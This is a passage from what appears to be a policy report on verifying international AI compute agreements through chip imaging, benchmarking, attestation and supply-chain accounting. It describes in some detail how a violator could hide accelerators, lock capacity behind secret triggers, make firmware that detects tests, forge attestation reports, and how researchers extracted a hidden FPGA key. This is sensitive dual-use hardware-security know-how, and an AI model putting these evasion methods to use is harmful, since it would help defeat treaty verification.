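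In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) exposed the transistor layer by removing the silicon from the back of the chip with a milling machine and a chemical etch, a shortcut that avoids removing the wiring layer by layer. A single round of imaging then showed the chip's standard cells.

The team had four chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, and their design files. It could not alter the finished chips, so one group made ten changes to the design files for each chip. These changes made the chip appear to contain four extra cells and six cells of the wrong type. A second group then compared images of the chips with the altered files, without knowing what the changes were or where to look.

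| Process | Cells | Area (square millimetres) | Hours of imaging | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.1 | 34 | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.8 | 23 | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.1 | 53 | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 1.0 | 36 | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The second group found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 extra cells. The three it missed were among the six swapped cells on the 28-nanometre chip. With only six cases, the true detection rate for swapped cells on that chip could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

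There was about one false alarm for every 6,600 cells. Dirt caused some of them. A speck of dust or a hair on the 28-nanometre chip can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The university expects a clean room and a microscope designed for imaging chips to improve the results.

This test covered only small areas. Imaging the transistor layer of a 100-square-millimetre die would take about five months at the speed the team achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, and would produce some 37,000 false alarms. A faster microscope would shorten the imaging, but someone would still have to review the alarms.

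#### Cells that look alike

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalyzed the same images to learn whether the misses were due to poor pictures or to the cells themselves. Each cell has a pattern of vias, tiny vertical contacts that appear as bright dots when the chip is imaged from behind. The team averaged the patterns of up to 50 cells of each type, which removed most of the noise. Its software then flagged any cell that matched another type much better than the type named in the design file.

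This method found all 24 swapped cells, including the three the earlier team had missed. On the 28-nanometre chip it also cut the false alarms for swapped cells from 343 to 91. It did far worse on the 65-nanometre chip, where it misclassified bright flecks in the pictures as vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms, compared with 6 for the earlier method. Dorschel and colleagues therefore recommend using the two methods together.

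They also found that some cells with different functions had identical via patterns, a limit that better software cannot remove. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each, and the 65-nanometre chip had several pairs that were nearly identical. In most pairs, one cell's output was the opposite of the other's. Sharper pictures of the same kind would not help much, because the averaging had already removed most of the noise. Some specialized imaging can distinguish such cells by the impurities in their silicon, but using it across a whole die would be expensive.

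Designers can defend against this attack by avoiding these cells. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine affected types from a 28-nanometre processor design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would not look like any cell that belongs in the design. The team also asks chip manufacturers to give every type of cell a distinct pattern. An inspector who wants this protection has to arrange it before production starts.

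A violator could not build a hidden accelerator by swapping a few look-alike cells, because an accelerator needs far too many extra gates. But small swaps could matter if a chip's declared performance limit depends on a few gates that lock part of the chip.

#### When the design itself contains the accelerator

Both studies look for differences between a chip and its design file. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original design is trustworthy and that any tampering happens during manufacturing or transport. In a compute agreement, the inspected party may have designed the chip. If that party put an undeclared accelerator in the design, the chip would still match the file.

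The inspector therefore has to examine the design as well. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors might evaluate chip designs and then confirm that a few randomly chosen chips match them. They propose this for chips with built-in mechanisms for enforcing an agreement, but the same steps would work for a chip that is supposed to contain no accelerator. If the inspected party won't share the design, the inspector can try to reconstruct it from the images.

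#### How much software can do

Researchers once traced circuits by crawling over printed photographs on the floor. Software now does much of this work. Karadağ and colleagues describe a shift towards using machine learning to recognize wires, vias and transistors, and some researchers have adapted SAM, Meta's general image-recognition model, to pictures of chips.

A model trained on one chip often does poorly on another, because materials, shapes and brightness vary. Labelled images for training are scarce, so some teams create artificial ones from design files. Karadağ and colleagues think full automation is unlikely in the near future. Their review covers papers up to December 2025, and stronger AI models may have improved image analysis since then. Better models would help less with polishing and etching, where mistakes are irreversible.

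The published research is also well behind the industry. Of the 40 papers on chip imaging that stated which processes they covered, only four dealt with 22 nanometres or below. Commercial laboratories sell analyses of newer chips, but customers rarely learn how often they are wrong. Even the academic results are hard to check. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce key results from only seven of the 187 papers, mostly because few teams had released their software or data.

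### X-ray images in three dimensions

X-rays can image all the layers of a chip without removing any, but no existing X-ray lens can focus them well enough to resolve the chip's smallest parts.

Ptychography forms an image by computation instead of with a lens. An operator moves the sample through a narrow X-ray beam in tiny steps, and a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step. The illuminated spots overlap, so each part of the sample contributes to several patterns. A computer uses this overlap to work out what structure would produce all the patterns. Repeating the process from many angles gives a three-dimensional image. The sharpest images require a synchrotron, a ring-shaped machine the size of a stadium that produces intense X-rays from fast-moving electrons.

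In 2024 Tomas Aidukas and colleagues at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute imaged part of a commercial chip made with a 7-nanometre process. Their resolution was 4 nanometres, fine enough to show individual transistors. The institute had set the previous record of 15 nanometres in 2017 and then struggled to improve on it, according to its *New X-ray world record*. The team discovered that the X-ray beam was wobbling, so it replaced each long exposure with many short ones, sorted them by beam position, and added together those that matched.

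The new method recorded 14,000 resolution elements (the smallest cubes that the image can distinguish) per second, 170 times the earlier rate. The team collected data for 40 hours, according to Physics Today (2024). At that rate, that comes to about 2 billion cubes, or 130 cubic micrometres of chip. The team had already ruined the chip by using a beam of ions to cut out the sample, which was less than 5 micrometres wide. Researchers often call ptychography non-destructive, and the X-rays did leave the sample intact.

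#### How long a whole die would take

The time needed to scan a larger volume is

t = V / (r³ × R)

where V is the volume, r is the width of a resolution element and R is the number of elements recorded per second. The circuits on a die of 100 square millimetres fill a volume of about a billion cubic micrometres if they are 10 micrometres deep. Because r is cubed, making the image ten times coarser makes the scan a thousand times faster.

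| Resolution | Elements | Time at 14,000 per second | Time at 40 times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nanometres | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 35,000 years | 880 years |
| 100 nanometres | 10¹² | 2.3 years | 3 weeks |
| 1 micrometre | 10⁹ | 20 hours | 30 minutes |

The last column is based on an upgrade to the Swiss synchrotron. Physics Today reported that the brighter beam could, in theory, reduce the 40-hour scan to one hour. The table uses the same rate for every resolution, but coarse scans would probably be faster because each element needs fewer X-rays. However, a die is wide and flat, which makes it harder to X-ray from all sides than a sliver on a pin.

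In an earlier experiment, the Swiss team handled flat samples by tilting them in the beam. The team imaged a chip made with a 16-nanometre process at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres, and could zoom in on chosen areas. An inspector could use this method to survey a die at a resolution of 1 micrometre and then examine a suspicious area more closely. At 14,000 elements per second, imaging a square 100 micrometres wide at a resolution of 20 nanometres would take about ten days.

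Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that X-rays can image intact dies but are still too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. They plan to speed up scanning by using the fact that chips are made of flat layers. This would also reduce the X-ray dose, which matters to an inspector who has to return the chip in working order, because radiation can damage transistors.

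#### Newer X-ray sources and laboratory machines

Brighter synchrotrons are coming into use elsewhere. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) reports a resolution below 8 nanometres at HEPS, a new synchrotron near Beijing. The team imaged a standard test pattern rather than a chip. Its software needed only about a tenth of the usual graphics memory, which would help with large scans because they produce so much data. If China and the United States agreed to inspect each other's chips, each could do such imaging in its own country, but would first have to transport the chips there.

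Machines that fit in an ordinary laboratory are also improving, but they are much slower. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes work with an electron microscope adapted to produce X-rays at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. With a new detector, the team imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a chip in just over 10 hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. The same region had previously taken them 240 hours. The team estimates that less than two hours would have been enough for a similar image.

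Even at two hours per region, imaging a die of 100 square millimetres would take about 190 years. The method also destroys the chip, because the team had to thin it until only six layers of circuitry and a little silicon remained. Their chip was made with a 130-nanometre process, which is more than twenty years old.

Commercial X-ray scanners typically have a resolution of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. Fonseca and colleagues say that the chip industry has no great options for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres in its own laboratories. This seriously limits engineers looking for a broken wire, but an inspector looking for an accelerator may not need such fine resolution.

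### Recognizing an accelerator by its layout

A neural network repeats the same multiplications and additions many times. Designers therefore build an accelerator by copying one small arithmetic circuit hundreds or thousands of times, usually in rows and columns. They put blocks of memory next to these circuits so that data reaches them without delay. The memory is even more regular, because it stores every bit in an identical cell.

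Arrays of multipliers and memory appear in an image as evenly textured rectangles. The control logic of an ordinary processor looks more like irregular speckle, because design software places its gates wherever they make the wiring short and fast. An infrared photograph shows these textures in the transistor layer. X-rays show mainly the metal wiring, but its density also varies from block to block.

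The arrays of multipliers are large compared with a micrometre. An accelerator that does 1 trillion operations per second, like the one in the Myriad X, needs about 500 multipliers if each runs a billion times a second and each run counts as two operations. At the H100's density of about 2.4 trillion operations per second per square millimetre, the accelerator would occupy about 0.4 square millimetres, a square about 650 micrometres wide. At ten times that density, the square would be about 200 micrometres wide and each multiplier about 9. A resolution of 1 micrometre would show both the array and its multipliers, though it is too coarse to show any of the cell swaps in the 2023 test.

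An inspector looking for an AI accelerator in images of a chip is looking for a kind of structure, so he doesn't need a golden reference, a known chip to compare it with. The method therefore also works when every chip of a model contains the accelerator. Industry analysts already label the blocks on die photographs, and have used such photographs to estimate that the NPU on Apple's A12 covers about 6 square millimetres.

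The analysts knew that the A12 had an NPU because Apple had advertised it. No published test appears to have measured how often people or software can find an undeclared accelerator, or how often they mistake something else for one. Mistakes are likely because graphics processors, radio modems and camera circuits also contain arrays of multipliers. A recognized array shows that a chip has hardware suited to matrix arithmetic, but finding out what that hardware can do requires tests on a working chip.

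If the inspector and the inspected party disagree about what a block does, delayering a copy of the chip could resolve the disagreement. Karadağ and colleagues describe software that groups the gates in a netlist into larger units and compares them with a library of known circuits. An inspector could use it to check whether a block declared as a radio filter is really a matrix multiplier, although errors in the netlist could make the result unreliable.

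#### Disguises and what they cost

A violator could try to hide the pattern by scattering the multipliers among the ordinary logic. This would lengthen the wires, making the accelerator slower and less efficient, but the multipliers would still take up space. The inspector could ask the inspected party to explain every large area of the die and then use the H100's density to estimate how much computing the unexplained part could do.

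If 1 square millimetre of the processor in each industrial controller were unaccounted for, that area could provide about 2.4 trillion operations per second at the H100's density, or 0.0012 H100-equivalents. The whole shipment of 5,000 controllers would come to about 6 H100-equivalents, compared with the 630 their power supplies could support. Like the earlier estimates from die size, this one is rough.

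Memory is harder to hide than multipliers. The smallest memory cells that chip makers build alongside logic take up about 0.02 square micrometres per bit. At that size, the 3.5 gigabytes needed for a compressed 7-billion-parameter model would fill about 560 square millimetres, more than two thirds of an H100's die. A small processor that runs such a model therefore needs separate memory chips. But an accelerator that only recognizes images needs a few megabytes, which the inspected party could describe as ordinary working memory.

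#### Can anyone verify an advanced chip?

Harack and colleagues consider advanced chips very difficult to verify unless the parties build them cooperatively. They are partly concerned with hardware that would itself monitor an agreement. A few hidden gates in such a chip could defeat the whole system, so the inspector needs to know that the chip contains only what its design shows.

The imaging research supports their view for chips of that kind. Scanning one die at 4 nanometres would take thousands of years at the demonstrated rate, and some cells with different functions look identical. Delayering also destroys the chip, so an inspector could only delayer a few chips and hope that the rest are the same.

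It is much easier to show that a chip contains no accelerator above a certain size. An infrared photograph or an X-ray scan at 1-micrometre resolution could provide good evidence of this in about a day without damaging the chip. Such an image could miss an accelerator that is small or disguised as something else, so the inspector should state the area of the smallest accelerator they could have recognized.

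Coarse images may also be easier to negotiate. Harack and colleagues point out that the design and manufacture of leading chips involve closely guarded corporate and state secrets. An image at 1 micrometre would show how the owner had divided up the die, but not individual transistors or their connections.

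## Testing whether a declared chip can do more than declared

An image of a die can show that a chip contains multipliers, but not how fast they can run or whether the owner can use them. Both questions matter when a chip's performance is understated, as in the earlier example, where the manufacturer declares a chip at 0.2 H100-equivalents but it can reach 0.4. The inspector already has the chip, and has to work out the most it could do with any software and any settings.

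### Ordinary products with spare capacity

Chip makers routinely sell chips that do less than their silicon allows. If a large die has a faulty core, the manufacturer can switch that core off and still sell the chip. The full H100 design has 144 cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, and the fastest H100 on sale uses 132.

Manufacturers also disable working cores to create cheaper models or to satisfy a rule. After US export limits kept the RTX 4090 out of China, Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090 D, which has the same die with 114 cores switched on instead of 128. The die has 144 cores in total, so if they all worked and were switched on, the chip could do about a quarter more than its rating. Factories usually disable cores by burning tiny fuses on the die, which is hard to undo, but some methods have been easier to reverse. In 2009, owners of certain AMD Phenom II processors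 found that a motherboard setting turned disabled cores back on.

Other limits are easier to lift because they depend on software. Intel's On Demand scheme let buyers of some server processors pay later to switch on accelerators already on the die. These accelerators handled jobs such as encryption and compression, but a manufacturer could lock a matrix unit in the same way. Nvidia's RTX 3060 graphics card went on sale in February 2021 with a limit that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within three weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit.

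Gaming graphics cards can also run at different speeds in different modes. The RTX 4090 does about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second when adding up the results at 16-bit precision, but only 165 trillion when adding them up at 32-bit precision, as training usually requires. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada workstation card uses the same die without this slowdown. A manufacturer that declared only the slower figure would therefore understate what the silicon can do by half, even though the figure is accurate for that mode.

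FPGAs are the hardest chips to rate because they can be reconfigured. AMD rates its Alveo U250 card at about 33 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.017 H100-equivalents. An owner could declare the card as a network filter, and the declaration would be accurate until someone loaded a neural-network accelerator onto it.

An agreement could avoid many of these disputes by counting all the arithmetic hardware on a die, whether or not it is switched on. This would somewhat overstate the capacity of accurately declared chips (by about 9% for an H100), because some disabled cores are defective and can't be used.

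### Documentation and firmware

The easiest test is to read the manufacturer's documents. Data sheets, programming manuals and patents often describe functions that the advertising leaves out. The inspector should also ask for documents that the manufacturer gives only to selected customers.

The inspector can next examine the firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its hardware. He copies it from the device's memory and uses a disassembler to turn the machine code into readable instructions. He then looks for code that sends work to an undeclared block, checks a licence or enforces a speed limit. Large tables of numbers may be the parameters of a neural network. He should make the copy himself from a device he has chosen, since the inspected party could hand over a version with the revealing code removed. Many manufacturers encrypt their firmware, so he may also need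 their keys.

If the inspector finds nothing, he has shown that the current software doesn't use extra hardware in any way he could recognize, but the die may still contain such hardware.

### Running AI workloads

A benchmark measures the chip's actual speed. The inspector records speed and power draw while the chip multiplies large matrices at every precision it supports and then runs complete neural networks. A chip declared at 0.2 H100-equivalents should do no more than 396 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so if it does 500 trillion, the declaration is false.

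A result of 390 trillion is much less informative, because it shows only that the chip can do at least that much. Software written for an unfamiliar chip is often slow, and the inspected party may be the only one that knows how to make it fast. The firmware could also recognize a test and slow the chip down. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Inspectors can make tests harder to recognize by writing their own workloads and changing them between inspections.

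The die's area gives a rough upper limit on the chip's performance, which the inspector can compare with the lower limit from the benchmark. At the H100's density, 396 trillion operations per second would need about 165 square millimetres. If the die measures 330 square millimetres and the benchmark reaches 390 trillion, the inspected party should explain what the other half of the die does. It may hold memory or radio circuits, which the inspector can check for in an image of the die.

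### Why tests miss rare triggers

A manufacturer could also lock the extra capacity behind a secret input, as the designer of a hardware trojan does with a trigger. Suppose the accelerator starts only when the chip receives one specific 64-bit value. If a tester sends n random values, the chance of hitting it is

P = 1 − (1 − 2⁻⁶⁴)ⁿ

On average the tester needs 2⁶⁴ attempts, which would take 585 years at the earlier rate of a billion per second. A full day of testing has about a 1 in 210,000 chance of success, and an even chance takes 405 years. Testing a million chips in parallel would give an even chance in three and a half hours, but the manufacturer can use a longer value. With 128 bits, the same million chips would need about 7.5 × 10¹⁵ years for an even chance.

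Testers looking for trojans try to improve on random inputs by focusing on wires inside the chip that rarely change value. Jain and colleagues describe tests that target one such wire at a time and happen to activate some triggers that depend on several. Testers can't cover every possible trigger, because the number of combinations grows too quickly with the number of wires a trigger depends on. A circuit with 10,000 internal wires has about 50 million pairs and 400 trillion groups of four.

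Some triggers require repeated activity rather than a single input. One type counts how often a pattern occurs and activates only when the count is high enough. Another uses a capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches and slowly leaks it again, so it activates only if the wire switches often within a short time. Jain and colleagues conclude that input-and-output tests cannot detect either type, because both are so hard to activate.

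A functional test that finds no extra capacity is therefore good evidence that none was carelessly left unlocked, but almost no evidence against capacity deliberately locked behind a long password.

### The hidden core in VIA's processors

Searches for hidden functions have nevertheless succeeded when the lock was weak or the searcher had clues. In *GOD MODE unlocked*, Domas (2018) examined the C3, an old processor from the Taiwanese company VIA used in PCs, cash machines and industrial equipment. He could not find a developer's manual, so he read patents, which described a second processor core beside the main one. A single bit in a control register would enable the second core, and a special instruction would start it.

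Domas tried to read all 4.3 billion possible register addresses and found 1,300 registers. He then measured how long each took to read. Neighbouring registers with similar functions take about the same time, so he could set them aside. That left 43 distinctive registers with a total of 2,752 bits, any of which might enable the hidden instruction.

Domas could not test every possible instruction. He put the upper bound at about 1.3 × 10³⁶, which would take 4 × 10¹⁹ years at a billion per second. His search program, sandsifter, scans the instruction set in about a day by skipping variations that change only the data inside an instruction. Even so, one scan for each of the 2,752 bits would have taken more than seven years.

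Domas solved this by finding out which bits he could set without crashing the processor. A second computer changed the bits one at a time and cut the power through a relay whenever the test machine froze. After about a week and hundreds of restarts, he set all the harmless bits at once and ran sandsifter, which found exactly one new instruction. He then spent three weeks running seven machines to work out the hidden core's instructions, and used them to give an ordinary program complete control of the computer. Wagenseil reports in *Hacker Finds Hidden 'God Mode' on Old x86 CPUs* that some C3 chips came with the core already enabled.

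This was about 15 years after VIA made the chips. VIA does not appear to have replied to the talk publicly, but it had already disclosed the feature. In a datasheet for a related processor, VIA (2002) gave the same register, bit and instruction, and stated that all C3 processors had an alternate instruction set. The company wrote that this instruction set was for "testing, debug, and special application usage" and invited customers with a justified need to ask for details. In the mailing-list post *OT*, Brinkhoff (2015) recalled signing a confidentiality agreement to get such details around 2002, though he was not certain the chip was the C3. Windows switched the feature off at startup, so Microsoft's programmers knew about it too.

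An inspector who had read the datasheet would have found the core in an afternoon. The search was feasible only because VIA had protected the core with one bit instead of a password.

Searches for undocumented instructions can also reveal AI hardware. Apple's M1 processor has matrix-multiplication instructions that Apple did not document for programmers. Independent developers worked out how to use them, largely by studying Apple's software. However, software controls many NPUs by writing to particular memory addresses, so a search for undocumented instructions would miss them. A search that finds nothing shows only that the chip has no undocumented instruction that works in the modes the inspector tried.

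### The hidden test commands in Actel's chips

Factories have to test the circuits they make, including any secret ones, so a chip's test port is a natural place to look for hidden functions. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, searched the test port of the ProASIC3, an FPGA that Actel made for military and industrial customers. Actel had advertised that nobody could read a customer's configuration back out of the chip by any method.

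Actel had not documented the port's commands. Skorobogatov and Woods learned the ordinary ones from programming files that Actel's design software produced. They then tried the remaining command codes and measured how many bits of data each accepted. An unused code selects a one-bit register, so any other length meant that the code had a function. They also recorded the chip's power draw during each command to work out which commands had similar functions.

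One undocumented command required a 128-bit key, which was too long to guess outright, but the chip's power draw changed very slightly when part of a guess was correct. With equipment built to pick up this signal, the researchers extracted the key in about a day; they estimated that a standard power-analysis setup would have taken 2,000 years. The key unlocked many of the hidden functions, including configuration readout. The whole search took two weeks, and they found the same access path in all the other Actel products they analysed.

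Actel published a paper on production devices in 2007, so the chips had been in production for at least five years when Skorobogatov and Woods discovered the access path. They called it a deliberate backdoor, partly because they found traces of it in Actel's design software.

Microsemi, which had bought Actel, disagreed. Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012) quotes it as saying the chip had "no designed feature" for bypassing the user's security. The company said in eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries* that it disabled an internal test facility in all shipped devices, and that the facility could be opened in a programmed device only with the customer's passcode. Skorobogatov wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi later confirmed that the path was the factory test interface. He also rejected press reports that Chinese manufacturers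 had planted it, a claim the paper never made.

The two sides thus came to agree on what the circuit was but disagreed about its purpose and who could open it. An AI agreement could make that dispute irrelevant by requiring manufacturers to declare test modes that change what a chip can do.

Neither case gives a detection rate. Both involved old chips much simpler than a current AI processor, and searches that find nothing are rarely published. The two cases do show that hidden functions can go unnoticed for years in widely sold chips, and that a few people with the right clues can find one in weeks.

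### Reconstructing a chip's logic

Reconstructing the circuit is the only test that doesn't depend on activating the hidden hardware. Software can turn images of every layer of a die into a netlist, a long, unlabeled list of connected gates. The analyst then has to work out what the gates do.

Karadağ and colleagues describe how researchers approach this. They first divide the netlist into modules, which is possible because gates in the same module usually have more connections to each other and sit closer together. Within a module, they look for gates that handle the separate bits of one number. Each bit typically goes through the same operations, so the circuits around the bits look alike. They can then match these groups of gates to known designs, such as adders and multipliers.

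This approach suits accelerators because their arithmetic circuits are repetitive. A lock that limits an accelerator's speed would be much harder to recognize, because it may be a few gates among millions. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces the field's progress from manual inspection to graph analysis and machine learning, and identifies problems that nobody has yet addressed.

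Of the 187 papers that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed, 77 are about analysing netlists. But this analysis requires a netlist, and few researchers have published work on extracting one from a recent chip. For an AI chip, the inspector would probably need the manufacturer's own netlist and some way to confirm that the chip matches it.

If the netlist is complete and the inspector can explain every large block, he has shown that the chip contained no undeclared accelerator, not even one that needed a password to start. No other test gives stronger evidence that an accelerator is absent, but this evidence covers only the chip that the laboratory took apart.

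#### Reading an FPGA's configuration

An FPGA's configuration is a file, so the inspector can examine it without imaging the chip. Most FPGAs load the file from a separate memory chip each time they power on. The inspector can copy it from that memory or record it as it loads. The inspector then has to decrypt it if necessary and convert it into a netlist, which requires knowing the manufacturer's secret file format.

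Research on these formats is less advanced than it looks. Several papers claim to recover 100% of a design, but Karadağ and colleagues found that some had tested this on circuits as small as a 3-bit adder. Most of the work covers AMD chips, and much of it relies on design software that AMD stopped developing in 2013. No published, peer-reviewed tool can convert every FPGA file into a netlist. Project X-Ray and IceStorm, both open source, are usable but incomplete.

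Some researchers skip the netlist and train software to recognize functional blocks directly in the file. An inspector might use such software to flag matrix multipliers. A clean result would apply only to that file, and the owner could load another one at the next restart.

### Software updates and attestation

If a chip's limit is in software, an update can make a test result out of date. An inspector could have tested an RTX 3060 thoroughly in early March 2021 and found its mining limit working, but that result would have been out of date within days. An update could also switch on a licensed accelerator or add an ordinary phone to a pool that trains a model.

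Inspectors could repeat their tests after every update, but manufacturers update some devices monthly, often to fix security holes. Attestation is a way to check the software remotely. The factory gives each chip a secret signing key, and the chip uses it to sign a report of the code it has loaded. It works in four steps:

1. When the device starts, permanent code in the chip computes a hash of the first program it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the program.
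2. That program computes a hash of the next one before starting it, and so on until the whole system is running.
3. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old report.
4. The inspector verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

This would let an inspector check all 5,000 controllers every day without visiting them. Nvidia's H100 already supports attestation, mainly so that customers can trust a rented chip with private data.

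Those customers trust Nvidia but not whoever operates the data centre. An inspector may have to distrust the manufacturer as well. If the inspected party made the chips, it could keep copies of the signing keys and use them to sign false reports about which software is running. It could also build a chip whose permanent code reports false hashes.

Owners can also attack the keys, because they have the hardware. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to read data travelling between server processors and their memory. They used this data to extract attestation keys from Intel processors and could then forge reports.

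Even an honest report covers only the code that the chip measures. A second core like the one in the C3 could run its own program without affecting the hashes. An attacker might also change a program after the chip has measured it. A hash only identifies a program, so someone has to examine each approved version to confirm that it keeps to the limits. Harack and colleagues argue that reliable digital verification usually requires examining the whole stack, from hardware to software.

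They expect this to become practical in data centres, where five years of serious effort could make rules about computation verifiable. But they expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after that effort.

Devices in ordinary use also lose power and network connections. If 1% of the controllers were offline at any time, about 50 would fail to respond each day. The parties would have to agree on how long a device can go without responding before an inspector may visit it.

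## Tracing chips from factory to device

An inspector who searches devices has to look everywhere an accelerator might be. With provenance, the documented and checkable history of a part from factory to device, the inspector can instead count the accelerators that factories make and trace them to their owners. If the count is right, the number he can't trace is the most that anyone could have hidden.

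Nuclear inspectors already work this way. They compare the material that entered a plant with the material that left and the material still there, and call any difference "material unaccounted for". They then check whether measurement error could explain the difference.

### Balancing a factory's books

Factories make many dies at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The balance for one factory and one type of chip is

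unaccounted chips = (wafers × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield) − chips sold − chips in stock

Yield is the share of dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of those that still work after packaging. A common approximation for the number of dies on a wafer is

N ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 63 dies the size of an H100's.

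Chip makers keep their yields secret, so the figures below are assumptions for an imaginary factory that makes only H100-class chips.

| Step | Assumption | Result for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | | 100,000 |
| Dies | 63 per wafer | 6.3 million |
| Working dies | 70% yield | 4.41 million |
| Finished chips | 95% packaging yield | 4.19 million |
| Advanced memory used | 5 stacks per chip | 20.9 million stacks |
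| Chips sold, from sales records | | 4.05 million |
| Chips in stock | | 0.14 million |
| Unaccounted chips | | 0 |

These records balance, but they would be missing about 84,000 chips if the factory made 2% more than the calculation shows. That is more than four times the 20,000 H100s in Parshall's example of a hidden data centre. If the same error recurred every year, the total missing would pass 400,000 in five years.

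Yield is the least certain figure in the balance. An inspector can count wafers, and the pattern the factory prints on them determines the number of dies, but yield changes from week to week and usually rises as a factory gains experience. If the true yield on 6 million dies were 72% instead of 70%, the factory would have made an extra 120,000 chips.

The inspector could count the scrap instead of relying on the yield. Every die either becomes a chip or goes to waste, so in this example the factory should be able to show 1.89 million rejected dies, plus about 220,000 chips that failed in packaging. To hide 84,000 chips, it would have to report about 88,000 working dies as rejects, which would be fewer than one in twenty of the reported rejects. The inspector would need to see the rejects destroyed, both to keep the count accurate and because a die with a few faulty cores can still do a great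 deal of computing.

Advanced memory provides a second check. An H100 uses five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 84,000 hidden chips would need 420,000 stacks. If the three memory makers' books were accurate to 1%, at most 209,000 stacks could be missing, enough for about 42,000 chips. A violator needs dies, memory and packaging for every chip, so the most accurate of the three accounts limits how many chips could be hidden. The violator could get around the memory account by using older stocks or a slower type of memory.

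### Chips that the balance misses

Tracing from factory to device suits data-centre chips because a few companies make them and each chip is valuable enough to track. Neural processing units (NPUs) come from many designers and production lines, and an inspector can't tell from a count of wafers which chip designs include an NPU.

Smaller dies also mean that each missing wafer could supply more processors. A wafer holds about 1,300 dies of 50 square millimetres, so at a 90% yield, five wafers would supply processors for all 5,000 industrial controllers. An error of 2% in accounting for a factory's 100,000 wafers could leave about 2.4 million such processors unaccounted for. If each contained an accelerator like the one in the Myriad X, they would total around 1,200 H100-equivalents, far fewer than the 84,000 from the same number of wafers of H100s. However, the balance would provide almost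 no information about a particular shipment.

Inspectors also cannot detect a chip declared as less capable than it is by comparing the number of chips made with the number accounted for, because the factory counts the chip correctly and only its description is false. Nor can they detect devices pooled for their combined computing power this way, because each device appears in the accounts as an ordinary sale.

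The accounting can also miss chips made before it begins. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100. An agreement that covered only sales from next January onward would miss such a stockpile unless the owners declared it. The parties would have to begin with an inventory of existing chips, and each would have reasons to leave some chips out.

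The balance also covers only factories the inspector knows about. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts reported 2024 production of Huawei Ascend 910B chips at 200,000, against roughly a million Nvidia chips legally delivered to China that year. A foreign inspector can compare the Nvidia figure with the records of a seller outside China. For domestic chips, the inspector would have to rely on figures from the country under inspection or track the machines and materials that its factories need.

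Even a factory that counts its chips accurately can list them under the wrong owner if a customer lies about who they are for. This may have happened at TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei. In October 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese customer whose design matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

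### Following individual chips

#### Control over manufacturing

The simplest way to trust a chip is to have it made in a factory you trust. The US Department of Defense has relied on trusted foundries for some military chips since the early 2000s, but few countries can afford a factory with the newest technology. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) puts the cost of a leading factory at $15–20 billion, which is high enough that even nation states outsource chip production.

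Trippel and colleagues studied what a dishonest foundry could add to someone else's design. They analysed more than 60 layouts of three circuits, protected by existing defences that fill empty space or crowd the wiring. Many layouts still offered tens to thousands of ways to insert a trojan. But the attacker had to fit it into unused space, because the customer would readily notice a larger die. This limit is a serious obstacle to a foundry adding an accelerator, which needs far more room than a trojan, though not to a designer who includes the accelerator from the start.

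Split manufacturing divides the work between two factories. One makes the transistors and the finest wiring, and the other adds the upper layers, so the first never has the complete circuit. This protects the designer from the first factory, but it doesn't stop the designer from deceiving an inspector. It could still help inspectors account for chips if the factories belonged to rival countries, because the number of wafers leaving one should equal the number arriving at the other.

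A designer can also lock the chip itself. In logic locking, extra gates stop the circuit from working properly until someone loads a secret key after manufacture. A factory that secretly made extra chips couldn't use them without the key. *Integrity at Every Link*, by Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers, describes a commercial processor that uses this method, the MiG-V, and notes that attackers have extracted keys from working chips by probing them and by deliberately causing faults. If every chip has the same key, one successful attack unlocks them all. The parties to an agreement would also have to decide who holds the keys.

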